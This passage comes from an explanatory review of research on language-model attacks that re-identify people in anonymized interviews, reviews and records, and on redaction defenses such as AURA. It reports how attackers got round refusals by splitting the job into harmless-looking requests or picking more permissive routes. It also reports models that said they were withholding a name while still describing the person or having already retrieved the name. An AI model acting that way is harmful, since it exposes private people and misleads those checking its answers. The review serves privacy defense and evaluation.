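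Refusals are a weak defense because much of re-identification is summarizing, searching and comparing, which people routinely ask models to do. Li reports that splitting the job into harmless-looking pieces got around the models' safeguards. On Anthropic's interviews, Wen and Li tried a version that never mentioned identifying anybody, and it still found 27 of the 43 people. Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies could detect such attacks, since each request looks ordinary.

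### Linking texts by the same author

Style can connect texts that share no searchable facts. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, tested this on 147,367 anonymous peer reviews from three years of a major AI conference. Their system takes one review and looks for others by the same person. Software narrows the pool to 2,000 reviews, then a language model compares them in groups of ten, and the most likely matches go on to the next round.

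Nobody outside the conference knows who wrote the reviews, so nine reviewers supplied 25 of their own reviews and said which of the retrieved ones they had also written. The system's top five results included another review by the same person in seven cases (28%), and its top 20 did so in 11 (44%). Random selection would succeed about 0.03% of the time with five picks and 0.13% with 20.

Random picking is a weak baseline, though. Reviewers mostly receive papers in their own field, so sorting the reviews by subject would also do far better than chance, and the experiment doesn't separate subject from style. The *ECHO* attack on peer reviews did separate them, and got more from content. With only 25 cases, the true rate for the top five could be anywhere from about 14% to 48%. The system links reviews to each other rather than to a name, but a reviewer who reveals their identity in one review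 is still at risk, because the linked reviews can then be attributed to them.

Other 2026 work extends the idea to texts whose authors have published under their own names. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes an agent that gathers possible authors of a news article and compares their styles using both measured features, such as vocabulary and readability, and the model's own impression. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) considers a referee with a few hunches about who wrote an anonymized paper. Referees seldom spend hours checking such hunches, but they can ask a model in seconds.

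### When the attacker names the wrong person

A wrong name can harm a bystander, as a planted false detail can. In AgentDoxx, when the right name appeared in the search results but the attacker settled on a different answer, that answer was another specific person in 81.6% of cases. Among actors, only 48% of the names the attacker gave confidently were correct.

The precision figures above probably understate this problem, because they come from tests in which the attacker could always, in principle, find the right person. Most people whose texts end up in a large dataset have left few traces online. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this. Let π be the share of people whom the attacker could find at all, r the share of those whom it names correctly, w the share of those whom it names wrongly, and f the share of unfindable people for whom it names somebody anyway. Then

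precision = πr / (πr + πw + (1 − π)f).

Suppose an attack correctly names 50% of the people who can be found (r), gives the wrong name for 1% of them (w), and gives a name for 5% of the people who can't be found (f). If everyone can be found, 98% of the names it gives are correct. If only one person in 100 can be found, about 9% are correct, because most of the names are wrong guesses for the other 99.

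Lermen and colleagues estimate that a version of their attack would still find 9% of the findable people at 90% precision if only one person in 10,000 were findable. By the formula, f would have to be below about one in a million, but their test included only about 5,000 people without a match, too few to measure a rate that low. The estimate must rest on the attack having made no false matches among those 5,000. That result could also occur if the true rate were as high as six in 10,000, in which case only about 1.5% of the names would be correct, so the experiment can't distinguish 90% precision from 1.5%.

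The 89–97% figure for confident names in AgentDoxx has the same limitation, because everyone in that test had a web page. An attacker running the same models on ordinary users' chats would probably wrongly name more people than that figure suggests. A wrongly named person may also find it hard to refute the match, because the redactor may have removed the details that would rule them out.

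## Which redaction methods hold up against an attacker with web search?

The original loop hides a fixed list of eight traits, but an attacker with web search can use any detail that can be looked up online. In the pharmacist's post, the loop would hide Leeds but leave in the two insulin shortages, because a shortage isn't a personal trait.

An obvious fix, letting the attacker inside the loop search the web, makes every round slow. At the four minutes and nearly 50 cents that Li reported per attempt, five rounds on all 1,250 Anthropic interviews would take more than 400 hours of machine time and cost up to about $3,000. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* proposes searching only once per document and using the findings to direct a loop that can't search. Li's group released this system, AURA, in May 2026, and the code is public as PEACH Research Lab's *AURA* (2026).

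### How AURA works

AURA takes one document at a time through five steps.

1. A model with web search tries to name the speaker and lists the details that its best candidates matched. Another prompt groups those details into broad categories, such as research area, software used or career stage, and adds them to the eight standard traits. For the pharmacist, it might add "incidents at work".
2. The original loop runs for up to five rounds against the longer list, without search.
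3. The software compares the loop's final text with the original and puts a numbered blank wherever they differ. Everything the loop left alone stays word for word.
4. A model fills in the blanks four times, which gives four versions. It can see the original wording but has instructions not to copy it, and not to restore anything a reader could look up, such as a named instrument or an exact sequence of methods. It also gets a summary of what the transcript offers a researcher, so that it can put back opinions, feelings and work habits.
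5. Further prompts grade the four versions, and the software picks one.

The loop therefore only locates the risky passages, and a separate step decides how to reword them. In one example, the speaker runs a small food business and teaches cooking at a neighborhood kitchen store. The original loop reduces this to working in services and teaching classes, while AURA keeps the catering and the cooking but drops the store.

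The grading produces three scores for each version n:

- Cₙ is how many of five features (occupation, experience, use of AI, region and stage of life) the version still describes too specifically.
- Sₙ is the total exposure. An attacker without search rates each trait on the list from 1 (hidden) to 5 (fully exposed), and the software adds up the ratings.
- Lₙ is the total loss of research content, with eight kinds of content rated from 1 to 5.

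The software discards any version with Cₙ above 2 and picks the remaining version with the lowest Sₙ, using Lₙ only to break ties. If every version has Cₙ above 2, it picks the one with the lowest Cₙ, breaking ties by Sₙ and then Lₙ. The example below uses invented scores.

| Version | C | S | L | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 19 | 14 | Loses on exposure |
| 2 | 2 | 17 | 21 | Ties on exposure, loses on content |
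| 3 | 3 | 15 | 12 | Fails the cap |
| 4 | 2 | 17 | 18 | Chosen |

Version 1 preserves more of the content than version 4 but still loses because of a two-point difference in a language model's ratings, which could easily be noise. However, AURA grades whole versions, so it can catch details that identify someone only in combination. The method from Pilán and colleagues can miss these because it attacks one replacement at a time.

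Counting its prompts, AURA needs one search run and up to about 35 ordinary model calls per document.

### Results on 53 interviews

The team tested AURA on the 53 Anthropic interviews that its own earlier search attack had solved. Each method sanitized all 53, and three models with web search then tried to name the speakers. An attack succeeded if any name or link it returned matched the answer experts had checked by hand.

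| Method | Named by GPT-5.1 | Named by GPT-5.4 mini | Named by Gemini 3 Flash | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
| One detailed prompt | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5% |
| One short prompt | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| Original loop | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA, list fitted to each transcript | 2–4 | 6–7 | 0–2 | 72.0–76.1% |
| DP-MLM, most random setting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
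| DP-MLM, least random setting | 8 | 10 | 4 | 59.3% |

The AURA row gives the range across three rewriting models (GPT-4.1 and two open models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family). AURA with fitted lists beat the original loop on privacy and utility against every attacker.

Presidio changed little, probably because Anthropic had already redacted the interviews and left few names to mask. The two single-prompt methods asked a model to rewrite the interview in one pass. The detailed prompt told it to keep the text as intact as possible, and the rewrite kept almost everything, including the clues.

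The test has no baseline of unedited transcripts. An attack had previously succeeded on all 53, but the same attack can fail when repeated, so Presidio may not be the reason GPT-5.4 mini missed some of the 13 speakers it did after redaction. When the team repeated attacks on 17 transcripts per attacker, the outcome changed for at most two of the 17. Sampling error is a bigger problem. Seven successes out of 53 are compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 25%, 12 successes with 12% to 36%, and zero with up to 6.7%. No single comparison would settle the case for AURA, which rests on the same pattern appearing with three attackers and three rewriting models.

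*Utility* here means how much a researcher could still learn about who uses AI and how. For each interview, the team listed facts about the speaker, such as "health services researcher" (340 in all), and facts about the speaker's use of AI, taken from human experts' notes (732 in all). A DeepSeek model then judged whether a reader could still recover each fact from the sanitized text. Researchers usually want to connect the two kinds of fact, so the score counts pairs:

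utility = Σ (speaker facts kept × AI-use facts kept) / Σ (all speaker facts × all AI-use facts),

with both sums running over the 53 transcripts. A transcript with six speaker facts and 14 AI-use facts has 84 pairs. If sanitization loses two speaker facts and one AI-use fact, 4 × 13 = 52 pairs survive, or 62%.

Nearly all of the loss came from the speaker facts. The original loop kept 95.9% of the AI-use facts but only 67.4% of the speaker facts, and AURA with fitted lists kept 96–98% and 70–75%, respectively. An attacker needs those same speaker facts, so a method that scored close to 100% on this measure would probably hide very few people.

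The team also asked crowd workers whether the rewrites introduced anything false, and they judged 87% of 122 AURA passages faithful. In a smaller comparison with 16 passages per method, 13 passages from the original loop were faithful, compared with 11 from the detailed prompt and 8 from the short one. One AURA rewrite changed a doctoral student nearing the end of a research project into someone who had recently finished one, an error that would have led a reader studying students to miscount them.

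*DP-MLM* replaces a text word by word, choosing substitutes with controlled randomness. It provides a form of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one protected input can change the probability of any output. Lower values of a setting called ε make the choices more random. At ε = 10 no attacker named anyone, but the output was gibberish, such as "compassion anderson hz vascular". At ε = 30 the attackers named at most two people, and 14% of the fact pairs survived. From ε = 70 upward, DP-MLM let attackers name more people than AURA with fitted lists did, and it also preserved less. Its best utility, 59.3%, was below the original loop's.

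### What the longer list added, and what the blanks added

Unlike the original loop, AURA fits the list of traits to each transcript and fills in blanks instead of publishing the loop's own rewrite. The team also ran AURA with only the eight standard traits to separate the effects of these two changes. The table averages the results over the three attackers.

| Version | Rewriting model | Average named, out of 53 | Utility |
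|---|---|---|---|
| Original loop | GPT-4.1 | 11.0 | 66.3% |
| AURA, eight traits | GPT-4.1 | 10.7 | 72.7% |
| AURA, fitted list | GPT-4.1 | 3.3 | 72.0% |
| AURA, eight traits | Qwen3.5 27B | 6.0 | 74.7% |
| AURA, fitted list | Qwen3.5 27B | 3.7 | 76.0% |
| AURA, eight traits | Qwen3.5 35B | 6.7 | 72.9% |
| AURA, fitted list | Qwen3.5 35B | 3.7 | 76.1% |

With the same model and the same eight traits, filling in blanks raised utility by 6.4 points and left privacy about the same. The 95% confidence interval for the utility gain is 0.1 to 12.7 points, so the gain could be close to zero. Fitting the list cut the average number of people named from 10.7 to 3.3 and lowered utility by less than a point.

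The team attributes the privacy gain mainly to the list, which is true for GPT-4.1. But the Qwen versions did much better than the original loop even with the eight standard traits, and the fitted list removed only two or three more people. Some of AURA's advantage may therefore come from the choice of model. The team didn't run the original loop on Qwen, which would have shown whether it does.

The fitted list was also tested under favorable conditions. The search in step 1 used the same instructions as the final attack, and the team chose these 53 interviews because such a search can identify the speaker. For the Qwen versions, a DeepSeek model did the searching, so none of the three final attackers had helped write the list, but they were still likely to look for the same sort of clue. In about 96% of the original 1,250 interviews, an earlier search did not identify the speaker. For those,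 step 1 would have less evidence to turn into new categories, and a better attacker might later find a clue that the first search missed.

AURA's five features come from interviews about AI at work, so a data holder with other kinds of documents would also have to write a new checklist of what counts as too specific.

### Simpler defenses on AgentDoxx

Wen and Li tested simpler defenses on AgentDoxx, their set of synthetic interviews with known answers. They chose 143 interviews, a mix of easy and hard cases, from those that at least one of 12 attacker configurations had solved, so the attackers' success rate without defenses is far higher than on the full set.

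| Defense | Characters changed | Mean success of 12 attackers | Best single attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Entity masking with Presidio | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Paraphrasing passages that a trained model marked as risky | 0.91% | 48.4% | 72.7% |
| Entity masking, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Redacting the passages that the trained model marked | 2.64% | 35.1% | 55.9% |
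| Replacing true details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |
| Telling the attacker to respect privacy | 0% | 21.6% | 58.0% |

The mean overstates how well every defense would work in practice because it includes weak configurations, such as GPT-4.1 Mini without search, which named only 11.2% of the speakers even with no defense. An attacker can pick a strong model, and the open model Kimi K3 was the strongest against entity masking and false details. No edit to the text kept the best attacker's success rate much below 56%.

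Entity masking again missed clues in ordinary wording, such as a job combined with a project and a number of years. Wen and Li report that at least one of the 12 attackers still named the speaker in 85.3% of the masked interviews. Kimi K3 alone reached that figure, so the share for all 12 together is probably higher. With false details, the best single attacker named the speaker in 56.6% of the interviews, while at least one of the 12 did so in 69% (99 of 143).

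False details did about as well as redaction while changing a third as many characters. However, Wen and Li's software worked from a list of each speaker's true attributes, which a data holder may not have. The test also didn't measure utility, and the number of characters changed doesn't show how much a false city or employer would mislead a researcher. Neither AURA nor the original loop was included in the test. AURA's low counts come from older attackers, so nobody knows how many of its 53 speakers Kimi K3 would name.

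### Learning what to redact from attack records

A small model that had learned from attacks chose the passages that Wen and Li redacted. *Neural Text Sanitization with Privacy Risk Indicators* (2023) compared several ways to decide which passages are risky. A model trained on human-labelled text came closest to experts' choices, but such labels rarely exist for a new kind of document. Web searches were also promising, though they depended on what search engines let software do. Attack records can provide the missing labels because they show which phrases an attacker searched for and which searches worked.

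In Wen and Li's version, GPT-5.4 mini receives a transcript, the speaker's true attributes, every attacker's search queries and results, and the reasoning of the three open models that reveal it. It marks the combinations of details that created the risk and copies out their exact wording, which the software checks against the transcript. Qwen2.5 7B then learns to mark the same passages from the transcript alone, so a data holder could run it on new documents without attacking them or knowing the speakers' attributes.

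Before training, the small model marked 8.2% of all characters as risky, and only 20% of that text had also been marked by GPT-5.4 mini. After training, it marked 2.7%, and the overlap rose to 77%. But it found only 52% of what GPT-5.4 mini had marked, up from 40%, which may be one reason attackers still succeeded so often. Attackers succeeded much more often when the marked passages were paraphrased than when they were deleted (48.4% against 35.1% on average), presumably because a paraphrase can keep the fact an attacker would search for.

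Other defenses also use the attacker's reasoning. TRACE, the system in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026), gives the redactor both the attacker's chain of inference and the specific words that revealed a trait. On synthetic texts, the attacker, GPT-3.5 Turbo, guessed the trait correctly on its first try 26.9% of the time when the redactor had both, about 31.5% when it had only one, and 37.1% when it had neither. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, and it couldn't search the web in this test. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* also bases its rewriting on its own agent's reasoning. The rewriting reduced the success rate of attacks on a fixed set of candidates to almost chance, and that of open-ended attacks to about 1%.

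Wen and Li trained and tested their small model on interviews that a single model had written around the same eight questions. Their model's performance on court rulings or chat logs, or against attackers whose records it hasn't learned from, is unknown.

### Writers the model already knows

Models can also recognize a writer from training alone, as they did some of the AgentDoxx speakers. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one text at a time, with no search, list of candidates or other writing samples. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer of 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Nobody had published those reviews or the reviewers' names, so the model can't have memorized the answers. It also gave the right username for 31% of recent Reddit comments.

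The team tried one defense, having Google's Gemini 4 Argon rewrite the texts to disguise the author's style while keeping the content. Two models then attacked the rewritten texts.

| Texts | Attacker | Named before rewriting | Named after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews | Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon | about 41% | about 15% |
| Reddit comments | Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 10.4% |
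| Research papers | Claude Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | 31.4% |
| Short stories | Gemini 4 Argon | 18.6% | 15.8% |

Rewriting helped most with private reviews and hardly at all with papers and stories, whose subject or plot remains recognizable in any style. The team didn't attack the rewritten texts with Fable 5.2, the strongest attacker on the originals. It also didn't test a redactor that removes content, such as AURA or the original loop.

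People who publish a lot face most of the danger. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the writer of 1–4% of texts by people they rated as completely unfamiliar, compared with 58–61% for people they rated as very familiar. One model's ratings also predict another model's accuracy. A data holder who knows who wrote a text could therefore have a model rate its familiarity with the writer's name, and withhold or heavily rewrite texts by people it rates as very familiar. Most hospital patients and office workers would be unfamiliar to the model, but a journalist or a frequent forum user might not be.

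### Telling the attacker's model to respect privacy

The lowest average attack success in the AgentDoxx test came from leaving the text unchanged and telling the model, in the attacker's prompt, not to identify, infer or reconstruct anyone's identity. This reduced average success from 75.1% to 21.6%.

Models varied widely in how well they followed the instruction. GPT-5.6 Terra on its highest reasoning setting named nobody in 143 interviews, while Llama 4 Maverick named somebody in 139. GPT-5 Mini on its lowest reasoning setting succeeded almost as often with the instruction (58.0%) as without it (61.5%).

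A model that withholds the name can still reveal the person. Across all the models, 989 answers named nobody, but 58% of these still described the speaker's identifying details. In one, the model wrote that it was withholding the identity, then described a research fellow in biochemical engineering, the two institutions where the person worked and an unusual type of lectureship, all of which anyone could paste into a search engine. In 37% of the 989 cases, the speaker's name had already appeared in the model's search results. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0% on naming but had retrieved the right name in 62% of interviews, so checking only its final answers would have made it look safe.

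Once a text is public, the attacker writes the prompt and can leave the instruction out. The model's refusals add little protection. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 when they sent the same comments through the API. An attacker can choose the more permissive route or run an open model. Lermen and colleagues suggest measures that don't depend on the attacker's model. Platforms whose data attackers match against could limit how fast software can read user data, detect automated scraping and restrict bulk exports.

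The instruction makes more sense when the data holder keeps the text and runs the model itself, as when a hospital lets researchers question its notes only through its own assistant. In Ko and colleagues' exercises where the user named a person to look for, a similar instruction cut GPT-5's success at linking records from 85% to 2%, but lowered the share of tasks it completed only from 87% to 82%. The hospital would still need to check what its assistant searches for. In one AgentDoxx run, a model returned an empty answer after sending the search service two queries that contained the speaker's real name.

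## How are privacy and usefulness measured, and when do the scores mislead?

Wen and Li counted a defense as broken when the attacker named the right person. Developers of redaction tools more often measure the share of revealing phrases that the tool covered, which is simpler. In *How do we measure privacy in text?*, Ren, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) sorted the privacy scores in 47 papers into six groups. The largest group, used in 18 papers, measures how well a tool removes identifiers. A tool can score very well on this measure and still let an attacker infer most of the facts about a person.

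### Covering words and hiding facts

To measure *span recall*, people mark the revealing passages in a text and count the share that the tool covers. Suppose the comment about the first iPhone reads "I was 9 when the first iPhone was released. Now I am 25." If people mark both clues and the tool covers only one, recall is one half, but the other clue still reveals the age. If they mark only "25", covering it scores 100%, even though the first sentence still gives the age away.

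*Entity recall* is stricter, since it counts a name or place as protected only if the tool covers every mention, but it still measures words. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared entity recall with what an attacker could infer. Human annotators listed facts about every person in 144 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which mention about four people each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then tried to infer those facts from redacted versions of the judgments.

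| Method | Direct identifiers fully covered | Facts the attacker could no longer infer |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging model trained on court judgments | 99.7% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4.1, told to mask listed categories | 100% | 67.4% |
| Original loop with GPT-4.1 | 100% | 35.9% |

The loop did badly here because it attacks and edits to protect one person, here the applicant. It hid 45% of the applicant's facts but only 36% of everyone's, so relatives and witnesses stayed exposed. On short synthetic online posts, the loop beat the masking prompt, 87% to 80%. The methods' ranking hardly changed when Oh and colleagues used GPT-4.1 or Claude Haiku 4.5 as the attacker instead.

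The right-hand column pools all the facts in a document, so people with many facts dominate the score. Suppose a judgment contains ten facts about the applicant and two about a witness, and the attacker can still infer three of the applicant's and both of the witness's. Pooling gives a score of 58%, because 7 of the 12 facts are safe. Averaging per person gives 35%, because 70% of the applicant's facts are safe and none of the witness's are. Both methods weight a passport number and a person's sex equally.

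### From guessed traits to a findable person

*RAT-Bench*, by Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026), corrects for that by measuring how far the guessed traits narrow down the US population.

1. The software draws a real record from a public sample of US census data and picks five of its traits, such as state, date of birth, race or occupation. It keeps the record only if those five would single the person out with a probability above 90%.
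2. It adds an invented direct identifier, such as a phone number, and GPT-4.1 writes a medical transcript, meeting transcript or chatbot conversation that conveys all six.
3. A tool sanitizes the text, and GPT-4.1 tries to infer the six items.
4. If the attacker gets the direct identifier, the risk is 1. Otherwise, the risk is the estimated probability that someone who matches the correctly guessed traits is the right person.
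5. A risk above one in five counts as re-identification, in line with the common rule that k should be at least 5.

A rough calculation shows why the weighting matters. Suppose the attacker learns the sex and exact date of birth of someone in a state of 600,000 people. If birth dates are spread evenly over 80 years, about ten residents match, so a random guess among them is right about one time in ten and the text passes. If the attacker also learns an occupation that one resident in 50 has, the expected number of other matches falls to 0.2, and a guess is right about nine times in ten. Recall would count the occupation as just one more missed item.

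| Share of people re-identified | Stated in standard form | Stated in unusual form | Only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited text | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Azure's masking tool | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 with one general prompt | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Original loop, given the exact list of items | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| Original loop, given 5 of the 15 items | 44% | 64% | 22% |
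| Original loop, given Presidio's general list | 56% | 84% | 26% |

Unusual forms include slang and odd formatting, such as a phone number partly written out in words. The loop beat every other tool when given a complete list of what to hide, but with an incomplete list it did worse than GPT-4.1 with a single prompt. Presidio failed to protect 88% of people in Spanish and 86% in Chinese, compared with 48% in English, while GPT-4.1 did about equally well in all three languages.

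These percentages are for people whose traits make them nearly unique, so they are better for comparing tools than for predicting the risk to an average patient. The calculation also assumes the attacker has something like the census, but it ignores anything outside the list, such as two insulin shortages in one winter. The column for implied traits can show little improvement because GPT-4.1 could re-identify only 32% of people from the unedited text. Krčo and colleagues tried newer attackers, but GPT-5 often refused to guess, and counting its refusals as failures would have made every tool look safer.

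### What "74% unprotected" means

The most quoted figure about masking comes from *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025), which reports that Azure's tool fails to protect 74% of the information in MedQA, a set of medical exam cases. The attacker already knows three facts about a patient, perhaps from social media, worded differently from the record. Software uses these facts to find the best-matching sanitized record. A language model then compares that record with the original, claim by claim, and scores how much information is missing, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

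Azure's output scored 0.26, meaning the method still found 74% of the information. But the unedited cases scored 0.15, not 0, because the software sometimes picked the wrong patient and the judge makes mistakes. The method could therefore have found at most 85%, and Azure left about 87% of that (0.74 / 0.85). This adjustment makes Azure look even worse, though the exam cases contain few names for it to mask.

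The word "information" is a bigger problem because it covers every claim in the record, including the symptoms and test results a researcher would want. A better measure of privacy risk is how often the software picked the right patient's record, which it did for 92% of the unedited cases, 79% after Azure and 54% after three rounds of the loop with GPT-4o.

Xin and colleagues also calculated privacy from word overlap, as many earlier papers do. On that measure, the unedited medical records scored 0.71 out of 1 for privacy and Azure's output scored 0.73. Because even unedited records score that high, the measure is useless as a safety check. Xin and colleagues describe their own score as one-sided too, since it can reveal a failure but can't certify that a dataset is safe.

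### Three ways to score usefulness

Researchers also measure usefulness by word overlap. BLEU and ROUGE, originally used to grade machine translations and summaries, count the words and phrases that two texts share. They take little compute and give the same result every time. However, dropping "no" from "no history of seizures" hardly changes the score, while a faithful paraphrase lowers it a lot. Researchers also disagree about whether a high score is good. Krčo and colleagues treat a high BLEU score as a sign of careful editing, while Ren and colleagues cite a paper that treats it as a sign of leakage. Pilán and colleagues instead compare the meaning of each replacement with the original and give more weight to informative phrases, so "monotheist" gets some credit as a replacement for "Catholic".

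Model judges can recognize a paraphrase, but two judges can disagree about the same text, as they did about SEAL's output. Judges also grade overall closeness to the original unless told what the text is for, and they may overlook a small change that matters to one reader, such as a student being described as a graduate.

Testing a downstream task avoids some of this, because it puts the sanitized text to use. In Xin and colleagues' study, Llama 3.1 8B answered 69% of the exam questions correctly with the original patient description, 67% with Azure's sanitized version and 62% with the loop's. With no description, it got 44%. The description therefore added 25 points, and the loop lost 7 of them, more than a quarter. Comparing 62% with 69% leaves out that proportion.

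The choice of task can also decide which method scores better. In *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) replaced the same words in German hospital letters with either invented substitutes or labels such as PERSON. They then ran a name-recognition program on both versions and compared the results with its output on the original letters. Agreement was 0.611 for the substitutes and 0.004 for the labels, mostly because the program does not recognize PERSON as a name. The labels did better when a model had to sort passages into sections of the letter. From a score of 0.749 on the original letters, the drop was 0.038 with labels and 0.072 with substitutes. A hospital that doesn't know what researchers will do with its letters can't tell from either result which version to publish. AURA's count of surviving pairs of facts also measures usefulness for only one purpose,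 studying who uses AI and how.

### When misleading the attacker counts as privacy

Attack accuracy also misleads when edits are false, as IncogniText's planted details suggested. *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface* tested this with a deliberately impractical editor. It replaced clues to a patient's sex with their opposites instead of removing them, writing "he" for "she" and "wife" for "husband". The editor misled the attacker, GPT-4o-mini, about the sex of 74% of the patients in MedQA, and scored as the most private of the methods on attack accuracy and several other standard measures. When the researchers told the attacker about the swap, its average confidence in the true sex rose from 0.25 to 0.77 on the same text.

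A score that measures how well the attacker separates men from women, regardless of which group it labels as which, would have shown this without a second attack. An attacker that labels men as women and women as men can still tell the two groups apart. That score ranked the swapping editor sixth of eight.

The same study checked how much the choice of attacker matters for honest edits. Switching the attacker to another model family changed the verdict in 124 of 504 comparisons between two sanitized versions. In 119 of those, the difference between the versions became statistically clear or stopped being so, and only five reversed direction. A ranking of methods seems to carry over to other attackers fairly well, as it did for Oh and colleagues, but the size of the gap between two methods does not.

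### Did the published attacks really work?

Ochs and Habernal examined four published attacks on masked or tagged text and concluded that all four overstated the danger, because either the model had memorized the texts or the facts were already public.

In the Swiss experiment by Nyffenegger and colleagues, redacting the rulings could not have hidden names that newspapers had already printed. In a study by Lukas and colleagues, the small models that filled in masked names had memorized them from the unmasked documents. Charpentier and Lison combined a search through background documents with a model that fills in masks, and in one case this method recovered the name of a Polish government agent. The agent was a public official whose name appeared in other cases before the same court, and the answer key had wrongly marked it as private.

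Patsakis and Lykousas asked GPT-3 to identify celebrities from biographies in which software had replaced names, places and other details with tags. It identified 59% of them, or 50% when invented details replaced the tags. GPT-3 had trained on the Wikipedia articles about the same people, and Ochs and Habernal found that ChatGPT could name one of them from a few keywords. That biography describes an outspoken actress known for a film franchise, and the model correctly answers Emma Watson. But the same tagged text would also fit Angelina Jolie. If she had been the subject, the attack would have failed and the same redaction would have looked safe. Kokmel et al. (2025), in *Striking the Balance*, similarly question whether the celebrity result shows recall or inference.

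Ochs and Habernal argue that researchers can't easily run a fairer test. Public texts may be in a model's training data, and companies rarely disclose what that data contains. If a model invents the texts instead, the attacking model may guess a name like "James Smith" correctly only because both models tend to pick it. A fairer test would therefore need private documents, which hospitals and companies have good reason not to share. The two researchers asked their university's ethics board for permission to use leaked documents, but the board refused. They conclude that public researchers currently can't attack redacted documents in a transparent and reproducible way.

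Two small tests used texts that the attacking model, gpt-oss-120b, was unlikely to have seen in training. One used 41 transcripts of travel videos, each with under 100 views and uploaded after the model's release. The other used 28 Czech court notices from 2018 that had been online only briefly at a public link, machine-translated into English. Presidio and a name-recognition model masked both sets, and the attacker had three guesses at the exact words under each mask. It recovered 19% of the 1,120 masked items in the transcripts and 5.5% of the 805 in the notices.

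The attacker's success on the transcripts came mostly from unmasked clues, such as a mention of the "I Love NY" gift shop. The names it recovered there were mostly those of public or religious figures, such as Buddha, and it never recovered a video maker's own name. In the notices, it recovered fewer than 1% of personal names, and it got those because Presidio had missed one of several mentions of the name. The exact-match rule also understates what a reader could learn. When the attacker guessed "Prague" for a mask hiding "the District Court for Prague 3", the guess counted as a failure even though it reveals the city.

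Part of the objection is hard to dispute. An attacker whose model was trained on the original documents effectively has a copy of them, and hospital patients don't normally face such an attacker. Results on celebrity biographies depend more on how famous the person is than on how well the text was redacted, so they reveal little about the risk to Marta. Research on anonymized tables has had a similar problem. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (Francis and Wagner, 2024) found that several prominent attack papers overstated the risk because they lacked a proper baseline. One of them covered the US Census Bureau's attack on its own data, which led the Bureau to redesign its protections. Francis and Wagner propose measuring how well an attack predicts the traits of people who are not in the data, and counting only the accuracy above that level as risk.

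But a real attacker can also read the news and use a model trained on Wikipedia. Some of the attackers in AgentDoxx named speakers from memory, without searching. Under EU rules, a data holder must expect attackers to search the web. A redaction also isn't harmless just because the name has already appeared in newspapers, since someone who links the name to the ruling learns everything else the ruling contains. So any estimate of what will happen to the people in a released text should include the knowledge that Ochs and Habernal want to exclude. Excluding it makes sense for the narrower purpose of finding out whether the redactor did its own job badly.

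Researchers can also get private text from volunteers and their own files, a source the two do not list. Ko and colleagues used their own group's ChatGPT conversations, and Desai and colleagues used unpublished peer reviews, so leaked answers can hardly explain why those attacks succeeded.

### A clinical study in which the attacks failed

The best recent evidence for masking comes from Maier and colleagues, who ran 13 detectors over 400 German hospital discharge letters and replaced any name or place that at least one detector flagged. Only one of 2,800 mentions of a person remained, but the detectors also flagged about 13% of the ordinary words.

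The team then tried three attacks. The first matched the most frequent invented names to the most frequent real names on a public list, and it identified nobody. The second compared the words around a person's name across letters to find the same person again, and it did no better than chance. In the third, gpt-oss-120b chose a name for one masked mention from ten candidates. It was right 8.5% of the time with invented names and 12% with labels, compared with 10% for guessing. In an October post also titled *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier (2026) concluded that with enough detectors "pseudonymising clinical free text has become very safe".

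The conclusion fits the attacks that the team ran, which all try to recover or match names. None of them uses details such as an unusual job or a rare illness to search the web, as the attackers in AURA and AgentDoxx did. The letters contained little that the matching attack could use, since it succeeded only 2.73% of the time on the unedited text and 56% of the people appear in a single letter. The researchers had also inserted the names into letters that were already de-identified, and they left the dates in. Overall, 9.5% of the letters still contained at least one identifier of a type that the detectors were meant to replace.

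The results on other documents show when recall is worth measuring. In a collection of 58,636 real e-mails, the matching attack ranked the right person first 72% of the time on the original text and 0.93% of the time after redaction. When the team required two detectors to agree before replacing anything, the number of names left unredacted rose from 152 to 1,816, and the attack's success rate rose to 5.09%. Maier recommends working on finding every name rather than on cleverer substitutes. That is sensible for names, but even a perfect name detector would miss identifying details that aren't names, such as the left shark.

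On published court judgments, gpt-oss-120b picked the right name from the ten candidates 34% of the time when labels replaced the names, but only 11% of the time when invented names replaced them. Maier and colleagues think that the model had memorized the cases, and that a conflicting name stopped it from recalling the real one. On the hospital letters, which the model is unlikely to have seen, neither version gave it an advantage.

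### What no successes in 53 attempts shows

After one version of AURA's rewriting, Gemini 3 Flash named none of the 53 speakers. Suppose that it would succeed on a share p of texts like these. The chance that it fails on all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

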